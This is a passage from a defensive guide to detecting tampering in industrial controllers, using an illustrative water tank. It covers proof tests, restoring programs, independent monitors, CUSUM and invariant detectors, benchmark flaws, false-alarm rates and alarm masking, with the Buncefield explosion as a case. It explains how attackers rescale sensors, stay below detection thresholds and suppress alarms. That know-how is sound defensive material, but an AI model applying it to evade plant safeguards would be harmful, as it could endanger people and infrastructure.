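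Monitoring emissions can also miss a disabled trip. Van Aubel and colleagues explain that if somebody removed the response to a high level but left the test for it, the program would behave as before until the level was high. To find the change, an engineer would have to exercise every path in the program, which usually means disconnecting the PLC from the process. They also warn that no two PLCs emit exactly the same pattern, even if they are the same model, and that industrial sites are electrically noisy. They expect the cost to limit the method to the most critical systems, probably as occasional spot checks. Power use can be measured instead, but this requires a connection to the PLC's circuits, which Han and colleagues say could disturb the controller.

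For a plant like the tank, a separate reading device and regular tests with real water would be a better use of money than emissions monitoring. When buying new PLCs, it is worth asking whether they support attestation, which component does the measuring, and who can change that component.

### Proof tests as a check for tampering

A proof test can avoid the problem of false reports because it shows whether the pump actually stops. Goteti, in *How and When Do I Validate, Proof Test and Re-Validate My SIS*, recommends bringing the process to its limit at the sensing device if possible, instead of sending an electronic signal from the transmitter. For the tank, this means filling it.

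The technicians first lift the float switch by hand while the pump is running to confirm that it cuts the power. This way, a failed trip cannot cause a flood during the test. They then repeat the real-water test described earlier, starting with 60% on the display. With the trip limit at 90%, the alarm should sound after 20 minutes and the pump should stop after 30.

Now suppose somebody has changed the level transmitter's settings so that it sends only 0.8 of the true level. Everything in the PLC matches the baseline, but when the display reads 60%, the tank is really at 75%. The float switch stops the pump after only 20 minutes, with the display at 76% and no alarm. The technicians know immediately that something is wrong, although checking the PLC's program and settings against the baseline would not have revealed it.

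A test can also miss a change that comparison would reveal. If someone added logic that disabled the trip only on a certain date, the trip would pass a test on any other day. A trip that works in manual mode but not during automatic filling could also pass, unless the technicians test both.

| Change | Would comparison with the baseline reveal it? | Would a network sensor? | Would a test with real water? |
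|---|---|---|---|
| Trip line deleted by a download | Yes, if the PLC reports truthfully | Yes, if the download crosses the monitored network | Yes |
| Trip limit raised to 100% | Only if it includes stored values | Perhaps, if the sensor recognises the message | Yes |
| Transmitter rescaled | No, unless the baseline includes its settings | Only if somebody did it over the network | Yes |
| Firmware altered to ignore the trip | Perhaps not | Perhaps, if it sees the update | Yes, if the firmware ignores the trip during the test |
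| Trip disabled on one date | Yes, if the PLC reports truthfully | It would see the download | Only on that date |
| Float switch rusted in place | No | No | Yes, if somebody lifts the float |

Ordinary test schedules are not designed to find tampering. Goteti gives an example of a safety controller whose self-tests find 99% of dangerous hardware failures within seconds, which lets it stay within SIL 3 with ten years between proof tests. Those self-tests would not detect a wrong trip limit in a program that otherwise ran normally, so the limit could stay wrong for ten years.

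He also recommends a full functional test of the software after changes to the firmware or the safety functions. That makes sense for approved changes, but nobody will have recorded an unauthorised one, so the owner should also test the functions on a fixed schedule. He advises including a backup of the running program in a proof test. Staff should compare the program with the baseline first, or the backup may preserve any tampering.

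### Restoring a sound program

Suppose a morning comparison shows that the tank's PLC contains an extra, unapproved line that keeps `tripped` off. The operators should make the tank safe before they look for an explanation, by switching the pump off at the contactor and disconnecting the PLC from the network. If customers need water, a worker at the tank can run the pump with the hand switch described earlier and check the level with a dipstick. The worker should not use the PLC's own manual setting, because it is part of the untrusted program.

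Next, before anyone reloads the PLC or turns it off, engineers preserve evidence by connecting the separate reading device directly to it and copying the running program, stored values and logs. They also photograph the key switch and display, and save the logs from the modem, firewall and workstation. This takes time when managers want the plant running again, but skipping it can leave the intruders in place, as happened after the first Triton shutdown. If turning the PLC off is the only way to prevent harm, staff should do so and accept the loss of evidence.

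The FBI and its partners warn owners to check that a backup contains no malicious logic before they use it. Automatic backups are a particular problem because if the plant copies the PLC every night and keeps the last 30 copies, a change that went unnoticed for six months is in all of them. The baseline should be safe because engineers replace it only after an approved change, but they should still check its hash against a written record and reread the trip logic.

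Engineers reload the PLC from a workstation they know to be clean, which may require erasing a workstation and reinstalling its software. If they suspect the firmware has been changed, they first reinstall it from the manufacturer's copy, or replace the PLC if they cannot be confident that reinstalling worked. They then load the program, settings and input/output configuration, and change the passwords. Finally, they read everything back with the separate device and compare it with the baseline.

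The PLC stays off the network while staff check the devices that were connected to it. The FBI and its partners advise reviewing the logs and configurations of modems, operator displays and workstations, and completely reinstalling any device that the attackers appear to have reached. Otherwise, an intruder who still controls the display or the modem could quickly regain access to the PLC.

After that, technicians test every trip and alarm, including those that nobody appears to have altered. For the tank, they check the normal stop at 70%, the alarm at 80%, the trip at 90%, the reset and the float switch. They also confirm that the trip works in both manual and automatic modes. A large plant may need days for this and might restart in stages, starting each unit only after its own protections have passed their tests.

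To return the tank to service, the engineers turn the PLC's key to RUN, remove it and reconnect the network through the gateway. Comparing the program every hour for the first few weeks would give early warning if they missed something. The FBI and its partners ask organisations to report such incidents, including the time, place and equipment affected. They also advise owners to test their backups in advance. Reloading a spare PLC once a year would show whether the stored files still work with the current software and whether anyone on the night shift can load them.

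### Logging duties in the European Union

Investigating a change is much easier if the equipment recorded it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires new machinery to keep such records from 20 January 2027.

Machines must collect evidence of any intervention in their software, legitimate or not, and of any modification to the software or its configuration. They must also identify the software they need to operate safely and make that information easily accessible at all times. A separate rule requires a log of interventions and of each version of safety software uploaded after the machine is put on the market or into service. The log must cover five years after each upload, and its only stated purpose is to demonstrate compliance on a reasoned request from a national authority.

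For machines whose behaviour can change through learning, the regulation also requires a year of data on the decisions made by software-based safety systems. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add safeguards specific to AI, according to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*.

These duties apply to manufacturers, including a company that builds a machine for its own use. They do not oblige the owner of an existing plant to add logs to old PLCs. The European Union's logging rules do not require the machine to store its records outside the controller. Buyers should ask for a way to send the records to a separate computer automatically, because an intruder who can rewrite a program may also be able to erase the record of the change.

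## Monitoring the process independently of the controller

A PLC's program can match its baseline while the tank overflows, as in the example of the rescaled transmitter. A test with real water would reveal the problem, but it might be run only once a year. An independent monitor is a device that checks the process or the program without relying on the controller. On the tank, it would measure the water level continuously. The owner has to decide what the monitor measures, which sensor and signal path it uses, what counts as abnormal, and whether it only warns people or also stops the pump.

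### What to measure, and with which sensor

To warn of an overflow, the monitor needs the tank level and the state of the pump. The cheapest source for the level is a splitter that copies the existing sensor's signal. This reveals a false reading introduced in the PLC or on the network. It doesn't help if somebody has changed the transmitter's settings, because the PLC and the monitor then receive the same wrong level. A second sensor, preferably of a different type, avoids this problem. If the first measures from above with ultrasound, a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank would be a good choice, because foam on the surface would not affect both.

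The PLC's pump output shows only what the PLC has commanded. A current sensor around the motor cable shows whether the motor is drawing power, and a flow meter shows whether water is moving.

A flow meter can reveal an attack that a false level reading hides. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) describes a trial at Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working purification plant in Singapore built for security research. One attack froze a tank's level reading at a normal-looking 790 mm while the real level fell. The pump ran until it had no water to move and became noisy, and the reading from the flow meter after the pump dropped to zero.

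### The path to the monitor

Adepu and Mathur also ran two versions of the same checks, one inside the PLCs and one using data from the historian, the database that stores a plant's measurements. At a 2017 event where outside teams attacked SWaT, the PLC version detected 21 of 31 attacks and the historian version detected 24. The three extra attacks had falsified data in the historian, which the PLC version never used.

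Both versions missed four attacks on the units that connect sensors to the PLCs. When attackers disconnected a signal, the PLC kept using the last value it had received, and so did both sets of checks. These attacks lasted only seconds, and Adepu and Mathur think the checks would probably have detected longer ones.

Whoever replaces a PLC's program can leave out the checks inside it, as with the checksums described earlier. Checks at the historian survive the replacement, but they depend on data that has passed through the PLC. The safest path is a wire from the sensor straight to the monitor. SWaT has a separate detector connected this way.

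The monitor still has to send its warnings to the control room, and a network connection between them could let an intruder in. A one-way link, or data diode, like the gateway described earlier for safety systems, solves this. It is typically an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the monitor's end and only a receiver at the other, so the monitor gets no confirmation that a message arrived. The monitor should send a signal every minute even when all is well, so that operators notice if the signals stop.

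To compare the second sensor's reading with the PLC's own, the monitor would need a connection to the PLC. The comparison is better done on another computer, which receives the PLC's reading over the network and the second sensor's reading through the one-way link. An intruder who takes over that computer can suppress the comparison but cannot reach the monitor, so a siren wired to the monitor would still work.

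### Rules that must always hold

The simplest definition of abnormal is a broken rule. Engineers call such rules invariants, meaning relations between measurements that hold whenever the plant is working properly. With the outlet closed, the tank could have these:

- If the motor is drawing power, about 1 cubic metre a minute flows in. If not, nothing does.
- The two level sensors agree to within 4 percentage points, since each may be wrong by 2.
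- The pump is off whenever the second sensor reads 90% or more.

The last rule directly checks whether the trip has worked, regardless of why it might fail. It should rarely cause a false warning, because normal fills stop at 70%.

Adepu and Mathur wrote SWaT's rules by hand from the plant's design. The version inside the PLCs detected 33 of 37 attacks in their own tests, but only 31 of the 49 attacks that outside teams launched over two annual events. Several of the missed attacks blanked a display or altered stored data without affecting the water, so no process rule could have caught them. Others went undetected because the rules were incomplete. For example, an attacker switched on a dosing pump without triggering a warning because no rule covered the water's chemistry.

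SWaT has 42 sensors, pumps and valves, few enough for engineers to write the rules themselves. For larger plants, software can extract rules from records of normal operation. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to screen data that several plants might pool to train a shared detector. It also tests the rules on SWaT's recorded attacks. Five rules detected 12 of 35 attacks, and nine detected 20. One of the detected attacks lowered a level reading by 1 mm a second while the flow meters showed the tank filling.

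The extra rules led to more false alarms. In the worst stretch of normal operation, 0.51% of readings broke at least one of the nine rules. At one reading every five seconds, that would be 88 readings a day. Nijsse and colleagues also found that how well the method works depends heavily on the plant. A rule cannot include a flow that no meter measures, and on HAI, a testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, their software found only three weak rules.

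### Predicting the next value

Rules like these work well when something is clearly on or off. For a level that changes gradually, the monitor can predict each reading and compare the prediction with the actual reading. The predicted tank level is the last reported level, plus the water that flowed in, minus the water that flowed out. The difference between the measured and predicted values is the residual, r.

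A monitor that checked each residual separately would need a limit high enough to avoid false alarms from waves, say 1.5 points. If the reported level froze while the pump ran, the residual would be −1 every minute, and the monitor would never raise an alarm.

The cumulative-sum test adds up small differences instead:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − d)

Here k is the minute number, and d is an allowance for ordinary noise. Each minute the monitor adds the size of the residual to the running total S and subtracts d. The total cannot go below zero, so an hour of small residuals does not offset a later deviation. The monitor gives a warning when S passes a threshold.

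Suppose d is 0.3 and the threshold is 3. An operator has left the pump in manual, the outlet is closed, and the reported level freezes at 70%.

| Minute | Real level | Reported level | Predicted level | Residual | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 70% | 71% | −1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 72% | 70% | 71% | −1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 73% | 70% | 71% | −1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 74% | 70% | 71% | −1 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 75% | 70% | 71% | −1 | 3.5 |

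The warning comes in the fifth minute, 20 minutes before the water reaches the float switch. If the reading had frozen while the pump was off and the outlet closed, the test would not have detected the fault until the next fill, because the level was not supposed to change.

### Slow deviations

Now suppose the reported level rises by 0.75 points a minute instead of 1. The residual is −0.25, which is smaller in magnitude than the allowance, so S stays at zero and the cumulative-sum test gives no warning. After 25 minutes the float switch stops the pump at 95%, while the PLC's reading is still 88.75%, below its trip limit.

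Comparing the two level sensors works better here because it uses the levels themselves instead of their minute-by-minute changes. The gap between their readings grows by 0.25 points a minute and passes 4 points in the 17th minute, when the water is at 87%.

The table compares the safeguards in three cases, all starting at 70% with the pump in manual and the outlet closed. The times are in minutes.

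| Safeguard | Reading frozen at 70% | Reading rises 0.75 a minute | Trip line deleted, readings genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% alarm in the PLC | Never sounds | 13 | 10, if its own line is intact |
| 90% trip in the PLC | Never acts | Too late | Never acts |
| Cumulative-sum test | 5 | No warning | No warning |
| Sensors differ by more than 4 points | 5 | 17 | No warning |
| Pump running with second sensor at 90% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
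| Float switch stops the pump | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The cumulative-sum test detects the frozen reading as early as the sensor comparison, but it misses the slow deviation. Neither check detects a deleted trip, because the readings are genuine and the water behaves exactly as predicted from the flow readings. The plain rule about the pump is slower but detects all three. An owner who could afford only one of these checks should choose that rule.

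Slow deviations can also occur when the pump is in automatic. In an automatic fill from 40%, the slowed reading would take 40 minutes to reach 70%, while the water would reach 80%. If the reading then followed the water down correctly, the 10-point error would remain. The second fill would end with the water at 90%, and during the third the float switch would have to stop the pump.

Reducing the allowance d to 0.1 would make the slowed reading set off a warning in the 21st minute, but waves and sensor noise would also cause more false warnings. An attacker who knew the new setting could also slow the reading less. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) therefore assume an attacker who knows the model and every threshold and always stays below the thresholds. The detection rate for such an attacker is zero by definition,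 so they instead measure how much damage the attacker can do without setting off a warning.

On the tank, an attacker can hide at most 3 + 0.3t points from the cumulative-sum test in t minutes, or 10.5 points by the time the float switch acts. The owner can calculate this limit without knowing anything about the attacker and use it to judge whether the remaining margin is acceptable.

Urbina and colleagues tried this on a SWaT tank where the PLC closes the inlet at 0.8 metres and the water overflows at 1.1 metres. They ran 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each. When the detector judged each reading separately, the attacks could spill a lot of water unless its threshold was so low that it gave many false alarms. A cumulative-sum test could prevent spills with one false alarm every 170 minutes on average. That average is rough because it came from eight hours of normal operation,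 which would have contained only about three false alarms.

In another SWaT experiment, the attackers kept an acid pump running while reporting that it was off. Only the cumulative test detected this. Urbina and colleagues also analysed traffic from a US water facility with more than 100 controllers and found that predictions based on two related signals left an attacker less room to act undetected than predictions based on one.

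Independent monitoring does not help if an attacker controls every sensor and actuator the monitor relies on, because the false readings can then match the monitor's predictions exactly. This is the best reason to wire at least one sensor directly to the monitor.

Another option is to disturb the process slightly and check that the readings respond. An operator could stop the tank's pump for three minutes at an unpredictable time during a fill. If the readings were a replayed recording, the level shown would keep rising. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) warns that such active tests can interfere with control, perhaps unacceptably in safety-critical systems. For example, a short pause that is harmless in a water tank might not be harmless in a chemical reactor.

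### Detectors written by a language model

Writing good rules and predictions requires an engineer who understands both the plant and the statistics. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, used a language model for this work. They gave it a description of the plant and a year of normal data. It proposed relations between measurements, tested each on the data and revised those that were too noisy. The finished detector is a fixed list of about twenty formulas that an engineer can read, and it runs without the language model.

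The team tested it on BATADAL, a simulated city water network with seven tanks and hourly readings. They scored detectors by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged time that was really under attack) with recall (the share of attack time that was flagged). Detectors designed by Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.878 on the test attacks, while the best of six statistical and machine-learning methods scored 0.504. Nearly all the gain came from attacks concealed by replayed or shifted readings. The older methods typically flagged the start of these attacks and then stopped, while the new detectors kept flagging them because the false readings disagreed with genuine ones nearby.

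Testing the formulas on data was essential. The score fell by 0.28 when the model had to write them from the plant description alone, but still reached 0.858 when the model had the data without the signal names.

No detector flagged more than 23% of the duration of one attack, which altered a tank's level reading on its way to a controller while the level in the plant's records stayed within its normal range. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues have so far tested only this one simulated network, and BATADAL's hourly readings are too infrequent for a tank that can overflow in half an hour.

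### Problems with the test data

Scores on SWaT are even better, but an owner should not expect similar results from a product installed on a real plant. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) reports an F1 of 0.879 for a fairly simple statistical method, and *Ti-iLSTM* (2026), a neural network small enough for modest hardware, reached 0.983.

Much of the difficulty lies in SWaT's attack record, which has about 450,000 readings taken one second apart. According to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), 12.14% of them, or about 15 hours, fall within attacks. Nijsse and colleagues mention a single disruption that lasted 10 hours. A detector that flagged only this disruption would score about 0.79, better than the 0.756 that their trained detector achieved. Some detectors come close to doing this. *Rethinking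 the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) found that two models trained without attack examples reacted mainly to one prolonged event and missed most others.

Some researchers also use a scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags a single moment of it. *Position* (2024) shows that random guesses can score well under this rule. It also calls SWaT a flawed and unreliable benchmark that researchers should stop using.

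Nijsse and colleagues found that SWaT's chemical analysers drifted so far between the normal and attack recordings that they dominated the detector's errors. Removing the analysers and correcting a scaling fault raised the detector's score from 0.27 to 0.756. On a real plant, probes foul and reagents run low all the time, and operators cannot delete the affected channels afterwards.

The range of attacks is narrow too. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis et al., 2026) sorted recorded attacks by how the readings behaved. Frozen values were typical of SWaT, while repeated patterns dominated WADI, a related water distribution testbed. HAI had more sudden jumps and sustained drift. Tuning a detector on SWaT may therefore give it little exposure to the slow deviation that nearly flooded the tank. SWaT's operators also ran each attack only once (Lamberts, Wolsing et al., 2023, *SoK: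 Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*), so the recordings cannot show how consistently a detector would catch it.

Another weakness of detectors trained on examples of attacks is that they can miss new types. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) withheld some types of attack from the training data of three such detectors. All three scored highly on the familiar types but largely failed on the withheld ones.

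### Why most warnings are false

*Ti-iLSTM* detected 99.2% of attack sequences in its test, missing 108 of 13,495, and wrongly flagged 2.07% of normal sequences (342 of 16,496). Attacks made up 45% of the test but are very rare in real plants, so most of the detector's warnings there would be false even if it performed as well as it did in the test.

Suppose a monitor with the same error rates checked the tank once a minute, and somebody attacked the tank for one hour a year. There are 525,600 minutes in a year:

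Genuine warnings = 60 × 0.992 ≈ 60

False warnings = 525,540 × 0.0207 ≈ 10,900

About one warning in 184 would be genuine, and staff would get 30 false warnings a day. The next table applies the same error rates to different shares of time under attack.

| Where the monitor runs | Share of time under attack | Share of warnings that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| The *Ti-iLSTM* test | 45% | 97.5% |
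| SWaT's attack record | 12.1% | 87% |
| WADI's attack record | 5.8% | 75% |
| HAI's attack record | 4.0% | 67% |
| Tank attacked for one hour a year | 0.011% | 0.5% |

False warnings often come in clusters, so staff might have to look into fewer than 30 separate events a day. Waiting for several suspicious readings in a row would remove false warnings caused by a passing wave, but not those caused by a sticking valve, which can cause wrong readings for minutes.

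Urbina and colleagues use the average time between false alarms, which is easier to interpret than a percentage. One false alarm every 170 minutes, which sounds tolerable in a laboratory, adds up to about 3,100 a year. If the tank is attacked once a year and the owner wants half of all alarms to be genuine, the monitor can raise only one false alarm a year.

Simple rules have a better chance of meeting that standard. Adepu and Mathur saw no false alarms from their rules during normal operation after the 2017 event. They exclude warnings about valves that opened too slowly because something really was wrong, which seems fair. A monitor that finds worn valves and failing sensors is useful even in the many years without an attack. With only a high anomaly score, a technician would not know what to look for.

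### Warning people or stopping the pump

Adepu and Mathur leave open what should happen after an alarm. Stopping the pump automatically would prevent an overflow, but a false alarm every 170 minutes would stop it unnecessarily eight times a day. If customers were drawing 1 cubic metre a minute and nobody restarted the pump, a tank at 70% would be empty in 70 minutes. Urbina and colleagues argue that an automatic response has to keep the plant safe whether the alarm is real or false.

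For the tank, the cumulative-sum test and the sensor comparison should therefore only trigger warnings. Each warning should list the measurements that disagree, so that somebody can check them with a dipstick. The rule about the pump running at 90% is dependable enough to trigger an automatic stop, but the owner would then have to design, test and protect the monitor as a trip. The monitor would also need an output to the contactor, which an intruder could use to cut off the water. If the owner wants the pump to stop before the level reaches 95%, a second float switch at 93% would be simpler.

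## Keeping alarms from being masked

Many of the checks on the tank work by warning an operator, as does the PLC's own alarm at 80%. A warning has to get from a sensor to a screen, and then to a person while there is still time to act. An intruder can interrupt it at any point, as the 2026 attackers did when they disabled alarms along with trips. Ordinary habits, such as turning down a horn that sounds too often, can also interrupt it.

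### From sensor to operator

Suppose an operator has left the pump in manual with the outlet closed. The sensor measures the rising level, and the PLC compares it with the 80% limit, perhaps after a short delay. The alarm, which has an assigned priority, travels over the network to the operator display, which shows it and sounds a horn. The operator presses a button to acknowledge that she has seen the alarm, then stops the pump.

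| Step | How ordinary practice can lose the alarm | How tampering can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The sensor sticks, or a technician forgets a forced value | Somebody freezes or rescales the reading |
| Limit | An operator raises it to stop a nuisance alarm | An intruder raises it past the trip |
| Delay | An engineer sets a long delay so that waves don't trigger the alarm | An intruder lengthens it to 20 minutes |
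| Priority | Engineers mark nearly every alarm as high | An intruder marks this one as low |
| Network | A cable or switch fails | A changed filter on a network device blocks alarm messages |
| Display | Another window covers the tank's | The screen shows a false, normal level |
| Sound | Staff turn the horn down | An intruder turns off the sound in the display software |
| Acknowledgement | The operator presses the button by habit and forgets the alarm | Software acknowledges it before anyone looks |

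The *Alarm Suppression* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, distinguishes between preventing an alarm from being raised and preventing anyone from responding to it. An intruder can do the second even while the alarm sounds.

### Alarms that sound too late

If someone raises the alarm setpoint from 80% to 89%, the alarm still sounds on every overfill, but the operator has one minute before the trip instead of ten. A long alarm delay also reduces the time to respond.

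| Alarm setting | Level when it sounds | Minutes to the trip | Minutes to overflow if the trip and float switch both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, no delay | 80% | 10 | 20 |
| 80%, 1-minute delay | 81% | 9 | 19 |
| 80%, 9-minute delay | 89% | 1 | 11 |
| 89%, no delay | 89% | 1 | 11 |

If the operator needs four minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and stop the pump, she can stop it at 84% with the original alarm setting. With the alarm at 89%, the trip stops the pump before she can. Nothing floods, so the change may go unnoticed, but the trip must now stop every pump the operator forgets. If the trip fails, she stops the pump at 93%, just below the float switch.

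The deadband, which is how far a reading must fall below the limit before the alarm clears, can also hide an alarm. With a deadband of 45 points, the tank's alarm would clear only at 35%. The pump normally starts at 40%, so after one overfill the alarm would stay on indefinitely, and the next overfill would not trigger a new one.

False display values, like those the FBI and its partners reported in 2026, can also silence an alarm if the display software checks the level against the 80% limit. On the illustrative tank, the PLC makes that check, so the horn would sound even while the screen showed a false 65%. An operator could easily take that for a false alarm, so the written procedure should require her to stop the pump first and then send someone to check the level with a dipstick.

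### The Buncefield explosion

On 11 December 2005, three alarms failed together at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, England, because they all relied on one gauge. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by Britain's major-hazard regulators, describes how a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol overnight. At 3:05 the gauge stuck, so its reading stayed below all three alarm limits while the petrol kept rising.

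The tank also had an independent high-level switch, which should have sounded another alarm and closed the pipeline valves. A padlock had to hold the switch's test lever in the working position. The installers apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, so they left it off. After routine tests, the lever either stayed in the position that disabled the switch or was free to fall into it.

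Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, just after 6:00. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

For two and a half hours, nobody in the control room realised that the gauge had stuck. The supervisors relied on alarms to tell them when to act, so silence suggested that all was well. They had one screen for the whole gauging system, and the window for Tank 912 was stacked with four others, at or near the back, where a flat reading was easy to miss.

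The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, but this did not fix the underlying fault. Nobody entered the failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. The screen also had a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and several supervisors did not know this.

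An alarm for a level reading that stayed constant during filling could have revealed the fault. According to the Competent Authority, later versions of the gauging system could raise such an alarm. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, reports that the installed version already had a similar function, but staff apparently had not set it up correctly for Tank 912. The accounts differ on whether the depot needed new software, but in both, no such alarm was working that night.

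Nobody had tampered with anything, although the system let all control room staff change the alarm settings. Staff in the control room could not have distinguished what happened from sabotage.

### When hiding an alarm is legitimate

Operators sometimes have good reason to hide an alarm. Two closely related standards, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682, govern how they may do it. The current edition of IEC 62682 is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) describes the three methods that ISA-18.2 allows.

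| Method | Who or what hides the alarm | How it comes back | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving | The operator, for a limited time | A timer restores it | A faulty sensor sets the alarm off repeatedly while a technician is on the way |
| Suppression by design | Logic that engineers have approved | The plant's condition changes | A low-level alarm stays quiet while the tank is empty for cleaning |
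| Out of service | Maintenance staff | They test it and restore it | A technician replaces the level sensor |

When an alarm is legitimately suppressed, the plant has approved the method, operators can see that the alarm is hidden, something brings it back, and the system keeps a record. Masking lacks at least one of these safeguards. The alarm disappears from the main screen either way, so operators can tell the difference only from the lists and logs. ISA-18.2 therefore requires a display of all shelved alarms and a complete list of those out of service. Siemens advises staff to review the out-of-service list before restarting equipment.

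A timer helps only if it brings the alarm back while there is still time to act. If the operator shelves the tank's alarm for 8 minutes as soon as it sounds, the alarm returns at 88%, two minutes before the trip. If she shelves it for 30 minutes and the other protections fail, the tank overflows before the alarm returns. The plant could forbid shelving for an alarm this important.

Some systems also offer one-shot shelving. According to the OPC Foundation's *ShelvedStateMachineType*, part of a widely used communication standard, this hides an alarm for its current activation or, if it is not active, for its next one. An operator who shelved an inactive overfill alarm this way could hide the warning of a real overfill months later, unless the system also set a maximum shelving time.

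Suppression by design needs particular care because it has no timer. According to WinCC OA's *Alarm shelving and suppression*, the manual for one control-room product, a shelved alarm stays active in the background, whereas suppression by design prevents the system from generating the alarm. The alarm log therefore has no record of it. The suppression logic also depends on a signal such as "tank out of service". Anyone who can falsify that signal can hide the alarm without changing its settings, so the approved list of alarms should record the signal too.

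### Alarm floods

Adding alarms can make operators less reliable, because each alarm takes time to deal with and people stop trusting alarms that rarely need a response. Under ISA-18.2, an average of one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and two in ten minutes is the most an operator can manage. Siemens reports that many control rooms average one a minute. Before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, operators had abandoned their alarm system as "more of a hindrance than a help".

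More than ten alarms in ten minutes is considered an alarm flood. Suppose a power dip sets off 40 alarms just before the tank reaches 80%, and the operator spends a minute on each in order of arrival. She gets to the tank's alarm after 40 minutes, long after the trip should have acted. If the tank's alarm is high priority and only two of the 40 are, in line with the standard's 5% target, she can sort the list by priority and get to it after two minutes. An intruder who marked all 40 as high priority would bring the delay back to 40 minutes without changing the tank's own alarm.

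Alarm specialists argue that plants need fewer alarms and that each one should be justified. Under ISA-18.2, a team reviews every proposed alarm and asks whether it indicates something abnormal, whether the operator must act to prevent a definite consequence, and whether another alarm already covers the same condition. ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms* explains that more thought at this stage should lead to fewer alarms.

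Existing systems can often improve quickly, because as few as 10 to 20 sources may produce up to 80% of the alarms. Siemens cites a study in which delays, combined with other changes to settings, cut the number of alarms by 45 to 90%, though this measures the operators' load and not how often they respond correctly. ISA's *Applying alarm management* notes that alarm floods can still occur after the basic improvements, since one event may set off many alarms at once. Plants can reduce floods further by suppressing alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state, but this adds logic that also needs protection.

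Security warnings, like other alarms, should go to someone who can act on them. A tank operator can do little about a wrong checksum, so that message should go to the engineer on call. The operator does need to know that the PLC has stopped running its program, because she may have to run the pump by hand. Removing an unnecessary alarm should require the same approval as changing a trip limit, because otherwise nobody can later tell whether it was removed as routine cleanup or as part of an attack.

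### Compare the live settings with an approved list

The approved alarm list records what each alarm should do and why. For the tank's high-level alarm, it would include:

- the limit of 80%, the delay, the deadband and the priority
- the consequence of ignoring it, which is an overflow
- the response, which is to stop the pump from the display or, if that fails, at the contactor
- the ten minutes available before the trip
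- a ban on shelving, and any signal that may suppress the alarm

Alarm priorities, shelving and sound settings often sit in the display software or on a separate alarm server, so the baseline comparison has to include those computers as well as the PLC. Siemens gives the example of a limit changed from 10.0 to 99.99.

*Control room management*, the US rule for hazardous-liquid pipelines in the eCFR, requires companies to identify, at least once a month, safety-related points whose alarms are inhibited or whose values have been forced for longer than the work required. Companies must also check alarm limits at least once a year and whenever they calibrate or change the instruments. A monthly search can find forgotten settings but is far too slow to catch an attacker, so the alarm settings belong in the same daily comparison as the program.

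Logs can reveal a change sooner. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Modify Alarm Settings* (2025) recommends looking for changes without an approved request, especially a wider deadband or a limit outside its documented safe range. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Alarm Suppression* (2025) also recommends looking for alarms that are shelved or acknowledged without a matching action by an operator. To limit false warnings, both recommend ignoring actions attributable to an authorised person or workstation, so an intruder using an engineer's account could escape notice. The comparison with the approved list would still catch the changed limit, whoever changed it.

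MITRE ATT&CK also suggests searching the plant's history for values that crossed an alarm limit without a recorded alarm. If a tank's level reached 84%, above its alarm limit, and the log contains no alarm, something between the PLC and the log has failed. This search can detect raised limits, long delays and suppression, provided the recorded level is accurate.

### Send a regular test signal

When no alarm sounds, operators can't tell whether conditions are normal or the alarm path is broken. Like the independent monitor, the tank's PLC could therefore send a signal every minute, in this case a test alarm that takes the same route as a real one. A small device in the control room could sound its own buzzer if three minutes passed without a test alarm.

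Electricity grid operators in North America already have to monitor their alarm software in this way. NERC sets the grid's reliability rules, and its *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) specifies that the monitor must not fail when the alarm software stalls. The tank's monitor therefore needs to be a separate device with its own power supply, since a program on the display computer could freeze along with the display.

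The operator would not see or hear most of these tests, because they would otherwise become a nuisance. Once a shift, though, one test should sound the horn and wait for her to press the button. The tests can reveal a dead network, a frozen display or a silent horn, but not that somebody has moved the 80% limit to 89%, because the test alarm does not use that limit.

### Put the critical alarms on a separate panel

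A few alarms should have their own sensor, lamp and horn, with no PLC, network or display software in between. The tank's owner could fit another float switch at 83% and wire it to a panel in the control room. This alarm would sound seven minutes before the trip, even if the PLC's level reading had frozen.

The PLC's sensor may read up to 2 points low, so the ordinary alarm should sound by the time the true level reaches 82%. If the panel sounds first, the operator knows that the tank is too full and that the ordinary alarm has failed. She should stop the pump at the contactor and treat everything on the display as doubtful.

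A direct cable is cheap if the tank is beside the control room. A tank several kilometres away would need a dedicated line or a separate radio link, and a siren at the tank helps only if somebody is near enough to hear it. The panel should also stay small, because 200 lamps would overwhelm the operator just as the main display does.

### Test each alarm from end to end

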